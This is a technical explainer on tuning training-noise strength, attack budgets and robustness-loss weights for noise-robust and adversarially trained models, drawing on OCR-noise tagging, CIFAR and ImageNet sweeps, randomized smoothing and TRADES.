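The sweep also measured its results on the test set, when it should have used a validation set. Picking the best of many models by test score favours models that were lucky on that test. Suppose all 48 combinations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The best would then score about 0.2 points above the average. That hardly matters for gains of 8 points on noisy text, but it is as large as many of the differences on clean text. The main comparison should avoid this problem if its values really were arbitrary and did not come from the sweep.

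The stopping criterion also affects the balance between clean and noisy text. Training stopped based on the average of clean and noisy F1 on the validation data, which weights the two equally. A developer who expected mostly clean text could give clean F1 more weight, and might get a different model from the same training run without changing α or η.

### What the five repetitions varied

Namysl and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, explaining that scores vary when taggers are tested on noisy text. They report standard deviations only for the noisy scores. Five separately trained taggers would also have had different clean scores, so they most likely trained one tagger per experiment and tested it five times, with new noise in the test text each time.

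On that reading, the standard deviation of 0.23 on augmentation's score of 84.79 measures how much the score varies with which letters the noise changed. It doesn't include the variation from retraining the tagger with a different seed. The clean scores have no measure of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell from the table alone whether a gain of 0.51 or a loss of 0.21 is real.

Results on other tasks are another reason for caution about small differences. In the dissertation, Namysł used the same α and η for part-of-speech tagging, where the model labels every word as a noun, verb and so on, and the measure is plain accuracy. With FLAIR and GloVe embeddings on English text, the results were:

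| Training objective | Clean text | Scanning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.03 | 72.03 |
| Augmentation | 93.49 | 83.17 |
| Stability | 93.61 | 83.62 |

Here stability training did better on both measures, and also on both lists of misspellings. Replacing GloVe with word vectors trained on web pages cut augmentation's clean loss from 0.54 points to 0.13. For syntactic chunking, which divides sentences into phrases, augmentation again did better, with a clean loss of 0.02 points in one test and a gain of almost 11 points on scanning errors. With α and η held fixed, both the clean loss and the ranking of the objectives depended on the task and the embeddings.

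### The 2021 follow-up

A year later, in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) kept α = 1.0 as the default but trained each tagger with five different seeds. They also made the tests more realistic by turning the test sentences into images, distorting the images, and extracting the text with Tesseract, instead of drawing errors from a matrix.

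The table shows F1 on English CoNLL 2003, with FLAIR and GloVe embeddings. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, which were at most 0.25 for the other columns.

| Objective and training noise | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no noise | 92.54 ± 0.08 | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| Augmentation, uniform | 92.39 ± 0.11 | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
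| Augmentation, confusion matrix | 92.56 ± 0.06 | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Augmentation, learned errors | 92.76 ± 0.07 | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |
| Stability, uniform | 92.04 ± 0.06 | 87.24 | 84.63 | 90.34 |
| Stability, learned errors | 92.24 ± 0.18 | 88.24 | 84.25 | 90.19 |

Augmentation with uniform noise did not improve the score on clean text a second time. It was 0.51 points ahead of standard training in 2020 and 0.15 behind in 2021. The score with augmentation barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39, but the score with standard training rose from 92.05 to 92.54, so most of the earlier gain came from a low baseline. That rise of 0.49 points is about six times the standard deviation across seeds, so a bad seed is unlikely to be the cause and some difference in the set-up probably is.

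With uniform noise, stability training lost only 0.06 points on clean text in 2020 but 0.50 in 2021, far more than the variation between seeds. The 2020 results therefore made both objectives look better on clean text than they did with five seeds and a stronger baseline.

Uniform augmentation again improved F1 on noisy text, by 3.3 points on Tesseract 4 errors, 5.1 on Tesseract 3 errors and 2.0 on misspellings. These gains are smaller than those of 2020, but the new tests were also milder. About 16% of the words in the Tesseract 4 test text had errors, compared with 36% in the text with simulated scanning errors.

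Augmentation again scored higher than stability training, by 0.35 points on clean text and by 0.4 to 1.0 on the noisy tests when both used uniform noise. It also scored slightly higher on part-of-speech tagging, where stability training had done better in the dissertation's earlier experiment with the same kind of embeddings. These differences are too consistent across seeds to be chance. But they were measured at a single weight, so they don't show which objective would score higher if each had its own best α.

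### Realistic noise

The "learned errors" in the table come from a network that Namysl and colleagues trained to imitate the errors of Tesseract 4. They rendered 10 million clean sentences as images in 90 fonts, added distortions, and ran Tesseract on the images. This gave them pairs of correct and misread sentences without human transcribers. From these pairs, the network learned to translate correct text into misread text, and Namysl and colleagues used it to corrupt the tagger's training sentences. The rows in the table use the version of the network that works on one word at a time.

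Learned errors raised F1 on the Tesseract 4 test to 89.39, compared with 88.01 for uniform noise. In 2020, realistic noise from a confusion matrix had brought little or no benefit. Namysl and colleagues suggest the matrix was not realistic enough. It had the right letter substitutions but spread them too evenly over the text, whereas in real scans many sentences come out perfectly and a few are nearly unreadable.

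If noise corrupts each word independently with a probability of 36%, a 20-word sentence has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of containing no errors. Almost every sentence has a similar, moderate amount of damage, whether the substitutions are uniform or realistic, so the tagger rarely trains on a noisy copy that is nearly clean or damaged throughout.

Learned errors had a clear advantage over uniform noise only on errors from Tesseract 4, the software they imitated. On Tesseract 3 errors and on misspellings, the two gave almost the same scores. Even on Tesseract 4 errors, uniform noise achieved 3.3 of the 4.7 points that learned errors gained over standard training. Uniform noise is therefore a sensible default when the source of the errors is unknown. When the source is known, imitating it can take little data. The error-generating network beat uniform noise on the Tesseract 4 tests even when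 it had learned from only 1,000 sentence pairs.

Retraining the embeddings helped about as much as adding noise in training. Namysl and colleagues retrained the FLAIR embeddings on text that Tesseract had misread, then trained a tagger on clean sentences with the standard objective. It scored 88.17 on the Tesseract 4 test, about the same as uniform augmentation with ordinary embeddings, but lost 0.45 points on clean text. Combining the new embeddings with uniform augmentation gave 90.12 on noisy text and 92.45 on clean text. Correcting the text with a spell checker before tagging gave only 85.80, even with every word in the test set added to the checker's dictionary. α stayed at 1.0 throughout, so these experiments don't show whether the best weight changes with the embeddings or the kind of noise.

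### The clean loss in part-of-speech tagging

With learned errors, clean accuracy in part-of-speech tagging fell from 96.96% to 96.76% under augmentation and to 96.65% under stability training. These drops are small but probably real, since the standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.07. But augmentation raised accuracy on the Tesseract 4 test from 86.97% to 93.65%.

Namysl and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on clean text to the share of words that the error generator changed during training, which was 19.5% for this dataset and 18% for the name-tagging data. They argue that the higher share shifted the balance from clean text towards noisy text. This is plausible, since more noise can have the same effect as a larger α, but a difference of 1.5 percentage points seems too small to explain the result. In the 2020 sweep, raising η from 10% to 30% increased the share of damaged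 six-letter words from about 48% to 87%, yet clean F1 in name tagging mostly held up. Part-of-speech tagging may be more sensitive to noise than name tagging. Testing this would require training the part-of-speech tagger with several shares of changed words while keeping everything else the same.

### A recent application

Researchers still use noise-aware training with settings they have not tuned. In *Noise-Aware Named Entity Recognition for Historical VET Documents*, Esser and Dörpinghaus (2026) applied it to scanned German documents about vocational training, some of them decades old. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to find job titles, skills and similar terms. The labelled data came from only 68 pages.

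They compared three versions of the training text and tested each model on real scanned text with its errors left in. Training on hand-corrected text gave an F1 score of 75.2, training on the uncorrected scans gave 77.5, and training on corrected text with artificial errors added gave 77.9. The artificial errors included common scanning mistakes more often than rare ones. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the experiment with different seeds and data splits.

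Esser and Dörpinghaus put one artificial error in each correctly spelled word. For a six-letter word that is an error rate of about 17%, which is within the best range from the 2020 sweep, but the number of errors is the same in every word. They did not vary the error rate or the weight of the noisy examples. The model trained with artificial errors also had twice as much training data as the other two (14,560 words against 7,280). Its lead of 0.4 points over the model trained on real scans could come from the extra data, the kind of errors or the amount of noise, and a comparison at a single setting cannot separate them.

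## Choosing the amount of noise

To choose the amount of training noise, developers can estimate how noisy the model's inputs will be in use and find the noise strength at which people can no longer recover the correct label. They can then train models at several strengths between zero and that limit, and use validation scores to choose the strength that best balances clean and perturbed accuracy.

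The first step needs only a small sample of real inputs. For scanned text, developers can correct a few pages by hand and count the characters that changed. For a camera, they can estimate σ by taking many pictures of a still scene and measuring how much each pixel varies. Attacks have no natural rate to measure, so developers have to decide which budget ε to defend against.

### Units of noise

The estimate has to be in the same unit as the training setting. Suppose a developer finds that 10% of the words in a sample are misspelled and sets η, the chance of changing each character, to 10%. That setting damages about 41% of five-letter words, so the training text will have about four times as many damaged words as the real text. For five-letter words, η should be about 2%.

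A 10% swap rate and a 10% replacement rate also do different amounts of damage, because swapping two neighbouring letters only misplaces them, while replacing a letter with a random one loses the original.

For images, a σ of 25 on a 0–255 scale is about 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, and some papers instead give the variance σ², which would be 0.01. Attack budgets per pixel value are also not interchangeable with budgets for the total length (L2 norm) of the perturbation. A budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total length of up to 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one.

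The same σ also does less harm to a larger image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows one photograph at two sizes with noise of σ = 0.5, and the larger version is much easier to recognize. Shrinking a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which divides the standard deviation of independent noise by 4. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the large image is therefore about as harmful as σ = 0.125 on the small one. A value of σ that works on ImageNet may be far too large for CIFAR-10.

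### The label-preserving limit

Developers can find the noise strength at which the original label stops being correct by showing noisy inputs to people who have not seen the clean versions and recording how often they give the right label at each strength. For text, Namysl and colleagues assumed a limit of about 20% wrong characters. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) shows MNIST handwritten digits that are mostly clear at σ = 0.1 and barely identifiable at σ = 1.0. A network trained with noise at σ = 1.0 also had much lower and less stable validation accuracy.

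A rough limit on the size of an attack is half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Based on the distances Yang and colleagues measured, this limit is about 27/255 for CIFAR-10 and 12/255 for SVHN. The usual attack size, 8/255, is below both.

Networks can still learn from data with noise far above the limit, but only crudely. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) studied small networks trained on images of digits, clothes and Japanese characters under extreme noise. On average, their outputs closely matched those of a classifier that compares the input with the average image of each class. Noise cancels out when training averages over many examples, which preserves the class averages but loses finer details. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased.

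The limit is where to stop the sweep, but the best setting may be well below it. The limit is less strict when the model also trains on clean copies. Namysl and colleagues trained this way, and even unreadable training text helped in their sweep.

### A sweep of attack budgets

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) contains the most complete recent sweep of attack budgets. Hou and Liu adversarially trained models at budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and tested each model at all five. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, under a 20-step PGD attack.

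| Training budget | Clean | Test at 1/255 | Test at 2/255 | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

The first increase in the budget gains the most robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 0 to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises accuracy on the 8/255 test by 20.5 points, or about 10 points gained for each point lost. The next two increases gain about 4 and 3 points for each point lost, and the last, from 4/255 to 8/255, gains only 1.5.

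The first step lowers clean accuracy more on some datasets than on others. With the same network, training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, it still raised accuracy under a 1/255 attack from 35.3% to 53.0%.

At most test budgets, the best model is the one trained at the same budget, because training at a larger budget lowers boundary error but raises natural error. Under a 1/255 attack, the model trained at 1/255 has 6.9% natural error and 6.3% boundary error. The model trained at 8/255 has less boundary error (3.8%) but more natural error (15.9%), so its total error is higher. Under an 8/255 attack, training at 8/255 instead of 1/255 cuts boundary error from 72.6% to 41.0%, a much larger change than the increase in natural error.

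Hou and Liu tested three datasets and two networks, which with five test budgets makes 30 comparisons. The matched model won 24 of them. The exceptions were:

| Dataset | Network | Test budget | Best training budget | Lead over the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 1/255 | 2/255 | 0.65 |
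| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 2/255 | 4/255 | 1.59 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 1/255 | 2/255 | 0.77 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet | 2/255 | 4/255 | 0.35 |

The results don't include standard deviations across seeds, so the smallest of these leads may be chance. But in all six cases, the best network was trained at the next budget above the one used for testing. One possible reason is that networks are less robust on test images than on training images, and training at a slightly higher budget makes up for some of the difference. A sweep should therefore include at least one budget above the one expected in use.

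The matched model is the best choice only if every input is under attack. Suppose instead that attackers control a known share of the inputs and always use a budget of 8/255, while the rest are clean. The scores above then give the following best choices for overall accuracy:

| Share of inputs under attack | Best training budget |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | 0 |
| 9% to 19% | 1/255 |
| 19% to 25% | 2/255 |
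| 25% to 40% | 4/255 |
| Above 40% | 8/255 |

A stronger test attack changes these thresholds. AutoAttack lowered the score of the model trained at 8/255 from 43.10% to 31.29%, and the score of the model trained at 4/255 from 36.57% to 26.78%. With these scores, training at 8/255 is best only when attackers control more than about half of the inputs. A developer who cares more about attacked inputs than clean ones would switch to 8/255 at a lower share of attacked inputs.

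### An attack on text

Matching worked less well when Hou and Liu tested it on text. They trained a BERT model to sort news articles by topic and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. In this test, ε limits how much a replacement's embedding may differ from the original word's.

The model trained at the highest threshold, 0.9, did best at test thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, for example, it scored 33.9%, compared with 29.6% for the model trained at 0.5. At a test threshold of 0.1, the model trained at 0.5 did best, with 87.1% against 82.5% for the model trained at 0.1. Clean accuracy ranged only from 93.1% to 94.5%, so training on stronger attacks did little to reduce it, and there was less reason to keep the training threshold low.

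However, high thresholds may exceed the label-preserving limit. A replacement word very different from the original can change what the article is about, so an answer counted as wrong may be right for the altered text. Before choosing the model trained at 0.9, a developer should have people read some of the attacked articles.

### Sweeps of random noise

Cohen and colleagues used random noise to defend against attacks. In randomized smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives the leading answer on a fraction p of noisy copies, no change to the input with a total length below

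R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. Because the program estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability (99.9% in the main experiments) rather than with certainty.

The formula shows what σ does. To guarantee a radius of 0.5, the classifier must agree with itself on 97.7% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5, and 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the required agreement, but it also makes each copy harder to classify. The best σ balances the two effects and grows with the radius:

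| Radius | Best σ | Accuracy guaranteed within the radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

These results are for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs, so each percentage has a standard error of up to about 2 points. The published table lists σ = 0.5 as best for a radius of 2, which is probably a mistake for σ = 1. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph the same way, the guaranteed radius is only about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

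Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, also used Gaussian noise, but they wanted a classifier that could cope with accidental damage such as blur, snow and compression. Earlier attempts to do this with Gaussian noise had found little or no benefit. Rusak and colleagues tuned σ. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further with noise on half of each batch.

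The best value was about σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of damage at five strengths, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of that gain came from test images with noise similar to the training noise, but accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1% without the noise categories, so the benefit carried over to other kinds of damage. Rusak and colleagues compared values of σ on ImageNet-C itself, which slightly favours the chosen value, but this bias is far too small to explain a 10-point gain.

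The best training σ was higher than any in the ImageNet-C test, where Gaussian noise ranges from σ = 0.08 to 0.38. Estimating the noise expected in use is a good way to start a sweep, but the best training noise can be stronger, especially when the model also has to handle other kinds of image corruption.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 reached 75.9% clean accuracy in Rusak and colleagues' study but 57% in Cohen and colleagues' study. Rusak and colleagues kept half the training images clean and add no noise at inference, whereas Cohen and colleagues trained only on noisy images and also add noise to every input at inference. Reporting σ without the share of training data kept clean leaves out much of what determines clean accuracy.

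Training on a mix of clean and noisy images can still leave a weak spot at noise levels between zero and the training σ. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that networks trained only on noisy images overfit to the training σ, doing well near that noise level and badly at others. Training on half clean and half noisy images reduced the problem, but the loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45, even though the images at 0.2 had less noise. Testing only on clean images and at the training σ would have missed this, so developers should also test at levels in between. Adversarial training with a limit on the total change did not have this weak spot.

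### Gains on clean inputs at low noise

In some sweeps, a little noise improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined noise with mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. They average either the images or the network's internal features, then apply additive noise, which is the same size everywhere, and multiplicative noise, which is larger where the values are larger.

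The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five seeds. The first row is mixup of images and features without noise.

| Additive noise | Multiplicative noise | Clean | Test noise σ = 0.1 | Strongest test noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79.7 | 70.5 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 36.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 55.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 66.4 |

The lowest noise level raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Doubling the noise from the third row to the fourth lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raised accuracy at the strongest test noise by 11 points, but did not improve it at σ = 0.1. A developer who expected only weak noise would choose the noise level in the third row. All three noisy settings beat the noise-free one on clean images, which fits Bishop's account of how noise protects against overfitting.

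The method does not always improve accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 95.4% with the middle noise setting, compared with 95.7% for feature mixup without noise. Lim and colleagues describe a possible "sweet-spot" where both clean accuracy and robustness improve, and say that increasing robustness further reduces accuracy. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) also reports gains on both clean and corrupted images.

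Two other sweeps from 2026 show the same rise and fall in other settings. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied both σ and the share of noisy images on CIFAR-10. Making as few as 5% of the training images noisy greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images. Clean loss stayed lowest at σ = 0.1, while σ = 0.5 made it worse, especially when a large share of the images was noisy. The loss on noisy images was also higher at σ = 0.5, which the paper suggests may be due to diminishing returns or too much smoothing. But each model's test images had the same σ as its training images, so the test at σ = 0.5 was harder. Comparing training levels fairly requires testing every model on the same noise.

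*Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) trained networks to mark defects in images of magnetic materials, using the same noise in training and testing. At a variance of 10⁻⁵ (σ = 0.003), noise training hardly helped, because networks trained on clean images still worked. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ (σ of 0.01 to 0.03), networks trained on clean images failed, while noise-trained ones stayed accurate. Above about 10⁻² (σ = 0.1), even noise-trained networks performed much worse. Noise training was therefore useful over a narrow range in this task. Many photograph classifiers easily tolerate the noise level at which that range ended.

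### When the kind of noise differs

A developer can choose the right amount of noise but the wrong kind. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, tested three kinds of noise on a tagger that labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical features. They damaged English text by replacing 10% of characters at random, by swapping neighbouring characters with 10% probability, or by scrambling the inside of every word. The accuracy of a tagger trained on clean text fell from about 95% to about 80%. Training on the same kind of noise as in the test brought accuracy back above 90%, with little effect on accuracy on clean text.

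Training on one kind of noise did not always help with another. Training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on words with replaced characters. Training on replacements helped with both swaps and scrambling. A tagger trained on swaps can rely on every original letter still being somewhere in the word, but replacements remove letters.

Heigold and colleagues concluded that a mismatch between training and test noise in the type of error can matter more than a mismatch in its density. On German text, taggers trained with 10%, 20% and 30% of characters replaced had similar accuracy across a range of test noise. Namysl and colleagues likewise got their best name taggers with noise rates of 10% to 30%. When the type of test noise is uncertain, mixing several types in training is reasonable. One tagger trained on a mixture of clean, swapped, scrambled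 and replaced text did well on all four.

Heigold and colleagues also trained German-to-English translation models on a mixture that was 50% clean sentences, 20% swaps, 20% replacements and 10% scrambled words. They compared models that read individual characters with models that read word pieces, which keep common words whole and split rare ones. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

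| Test text | Word pieces, clean training | Word pieces, noisy training | Characters, clean training | Characters, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| 5% swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| 5% replacements | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled words | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

The same noise lowered the word-piece model's score on clean text by 1.2 points and the character model's by only 0.1. A single typo can break a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces, so a word-piece model has more to learn from noisy text. The best amount of noise may therefore depend on how the model splits its input, and developers who change the splitting method should repeat the sweep. These models are old, and current language models behave differently in some respects, but most still use word pieces.

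### Training over a range of levels

If the noise varies in deployment, a developer can draw a new strength for each training example instead of fixing one. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) uses a stability penalty and draws σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum, so the maximum is the only noise setting the developer has to choose.

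In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remove noise from images. Networks trained at a single σ worked well only near that σ, and did worse even on images with less noise. A network trained on random values of σ worked over a wide range, and could restore most of the content of some images that were too noisy for people to recognize.

You et al. used this network to defend against attacks by adding noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes, then removing all the noise before classifying the image. On ImageNet, the undefended classifier had 82.6% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding noise of σ = 70 (on the 0 to 255 scale) gave 78.7% clean accuracy and 23.2% under AutoAttack, while σ = 140 gave 70.7% and 33.7%. Because the network can handle both noise levels, the user can choose between them after training.

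Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single well-chosen σ was better. Drawing σ from five values between 0.08 and 0.38 gave 45.2% accuracy on the ImageNet-C categories other than noise, compared with 47.1% for σ = 0.5. However, all five values were below 0.5, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of varying σ from that of using weaker noise. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 76.1% with the five values and 75.9% with the single value.

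For attacks, Hou and Liu compared fixed budgets with budgets drawn uniformly at random. They also built a network that takes the budget as an extra input. A small added part turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each of the network's internal features:

adjusted feature = (1 + Γ(ε)) × feature + B(ε)

During training, the software draws a budget, attacks the image within it, and gives the network the same budget as input. The added part increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. In every layer that Hou and Liu examined, the network learned to scale its features by a smaller factor when the budget was larger, much as noise reduced the slope w in the linear example.

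The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks. The average gives equal weight to all five tests.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.62 |
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 |
| Random budget | 87.59 | 83.78 | 78.58 | 67.01 | 39.21 | 71.23 |
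| Budget as input, always set to 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| Budget as input, set to the true value | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |

Training with random budgets produced a model whose results fell between those of the two fixed-budget models, with a slightly better average. It was 2.6 points more accurate than the model trained at 4/255 on the strongest attack and 0.9 points less accurate on clean images. A well-chosen fixed budget does nearly as well, so the main benefit of random budgets is that the developer doesn't have to pick one.

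The last row requires the true attack budget, which a defender rarely knows. The network reaches 93.85% on clean images only when its budget input is set for clean images, and with that setting its accuracy under an 8/255 attack is only 11.68%. The row in which the budget input is always 8/255 is a fairer comparison. That version beats fixed training at 8/255 in every column, and it also beats the version given the true budget when the attack is 4/255.

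AutoAttack reverses that result at 8/255, where the network with the budget input scored 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. With the larger WideResNet, the scores were 24.47% and 37.51%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-budget model under every attack. The budget-input network's score fell by about 20 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 12 for the fixed-budget ResNet-18, so PGD probably overstated the budget-input network's robustness.

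Results on Tiny-ImageNet were also weaker. With ResNet-18, the network with the budget input scored below the matched fixed-budget model in all five tests, including 55.0% against 60.4% on clean images. With WideResNet, it scored 21.8% at 8/255, against 39.6% for the matched model. The budget input is promising for systems that can estimate the strength of an attack, but the evidence so far does not support replacing ordinary adversarial training with this method.

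Developers who train over a range also have to decide how often to draw a budget of zero, which leaves the image clean. Hou and Liu raised this probability from 20% to 50% for their network. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.7% while accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 18.0%. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet, clean accuracy rose only from 94.2% to 94.9%, and accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.3% to 43.7%. Because the trade-off differed between the two setups, the sweep should include the share of clean images as well as the maximum budget.

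## Choosing the weight of the robustness objective

To choose the robustness weight α, developers usually train models at several values and compare their clean and perturbed accuracy on a validation set. Doubling the value each time (0.5, 1, 2, 4) works well because α sets a ratio between two losses. The best value depends on the network, the amount of noise and the loss that α multiplies, so a value from another paper is only a starting point.

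### What the weight changes

Write L for the clean loss and L̃ for the loss on the noisy copy, and let g and g̃ be their gradients, which give the direction and rate at which each loss changes with the model's parameters. The gradient of the augmentation objective L + αL̃ is

g + αg̃ = (1 + α) × [(1 − w)g + wg̃], where w = α/(1 + α)

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of the two gradients, with weight w on the noisy copy's gradient. The factor 1 + α scales up the whole gradient. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so raising α from 1 to 5 raises the noisy copy's weight from 0.50 to 0.83 and also has the same effect as tripling the learning rate.

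The objective (1 − w)L + wL̃ avoids the second effect. The two forms convert as follows:

| α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Going from α = 5 to α = 10 raises w only from 0.83 to 0.91, so large values of α differ less than they seem to. Setting w = 1 drops the clean loss completely, which no finite α can do.

Whether the longer gradient matters depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of the effect. With plain gradient descent, a larger α also weakens weight decay relative to the gradient, because the gradient grows while weight decay pulls each parameter towards zero as strongly as before. This could matter in practice, since Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, found that removing weight decay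 lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.1 points.

Namysl and colleagues trained with the loss L + αL̃ and got lower clean scores at α = 5. If they used plain gradient descent, the larger steps that come with a larger α may explain part of that drop.

### Equal weights on different losses

The same α can have quite different effects in the augmentation and stability objectives. Take again the tagger that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on "Poland" and 0.3 on "Po'land". The model's score for a word is the log of the odds it gives the correct label, and the gradient with respect to that score measures how strongly a loss pushes it up or down. With α = 1, the pushes are:

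| Loss term | Push on the clean score | Push on the noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | up 0.10 | none |
| Labelled loss on the noisy copy | none | up 0.70 |
| Stability penalty (KL divergence) | down 0.27 | up 0.60 |

Both robustness terms push the noisy score up by a similar amount. But the stability penalty also pushes the clean score down, because lowering confidence in "Poland" on the clean copy also helps the two outputs match. When α is above about 0.36, this downward push is stronger than the clean loss's upward push. The labelled loss doesn't directly affect the clean score, but it can affect clean accuracy indirectly because the two copies share parameters.

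The table also shows that at w = 0.5 the labelled loss on the noisy copy has seven times as much influence as the loss on the clean copy, because the model does worse on the noisy copy.

The difference is largest at high weights. A model trained almost entirely on the labelled noisy loss still learns the task, but one trained almost entirely on the stability penalty can satisfy it by giving every input the same output. In the linear example, stability training at α = 1 already gave the same model as augmentation with the clean loss removed.

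### The TRADES loss

TRADES uses a stability penalty with an attack in place of random noise. For images with several classes, its loss is

L(x, y) + (1/λ) × KL(f(x), f(x̃)), where x̃ is the input within distance ε of x that makes the KL divergence largest

The robustness weight α is therefore 1/λ, so a larger λ means less emphasis on robustness. The published code avoids this inversion by calling the weight beta. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each training step worked like this:

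1. Copy each image in the batch and add a tiny amount of Gaussian noise (σ = 0.001). Without the noise, the image and its copy would have the same output. The divergence would be at its minimum of zero, and its gradient would give the attack no direction to follow.
2. Run 10 steps of PGD on the copy to increase the divergence, with a budget of 0.031. Each step changes every pixel value by 0.007.
3. Add the clean loss to 1/λ times the divergence, average over the batch, and adjust the network's parameters once.

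The attack looks for an altered copy of the image on which the network's output differs from its output on the original, so it doesn't use the correct label. It doesn't use the weight either, because step 2 depends only on the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the divergence by a positive number doesn't change that sign. The budget therefore controls which altered images the network trains on, while the weight controls how strongly it responds to them.

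### Exchange rates

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of ten robustness weights between 0.1 and 5 and tested each model with a 20-step PGD attack. The last column below is the gain in robust accuracy from the previous row divided by the loss in clean accuracy.

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
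| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.3 |

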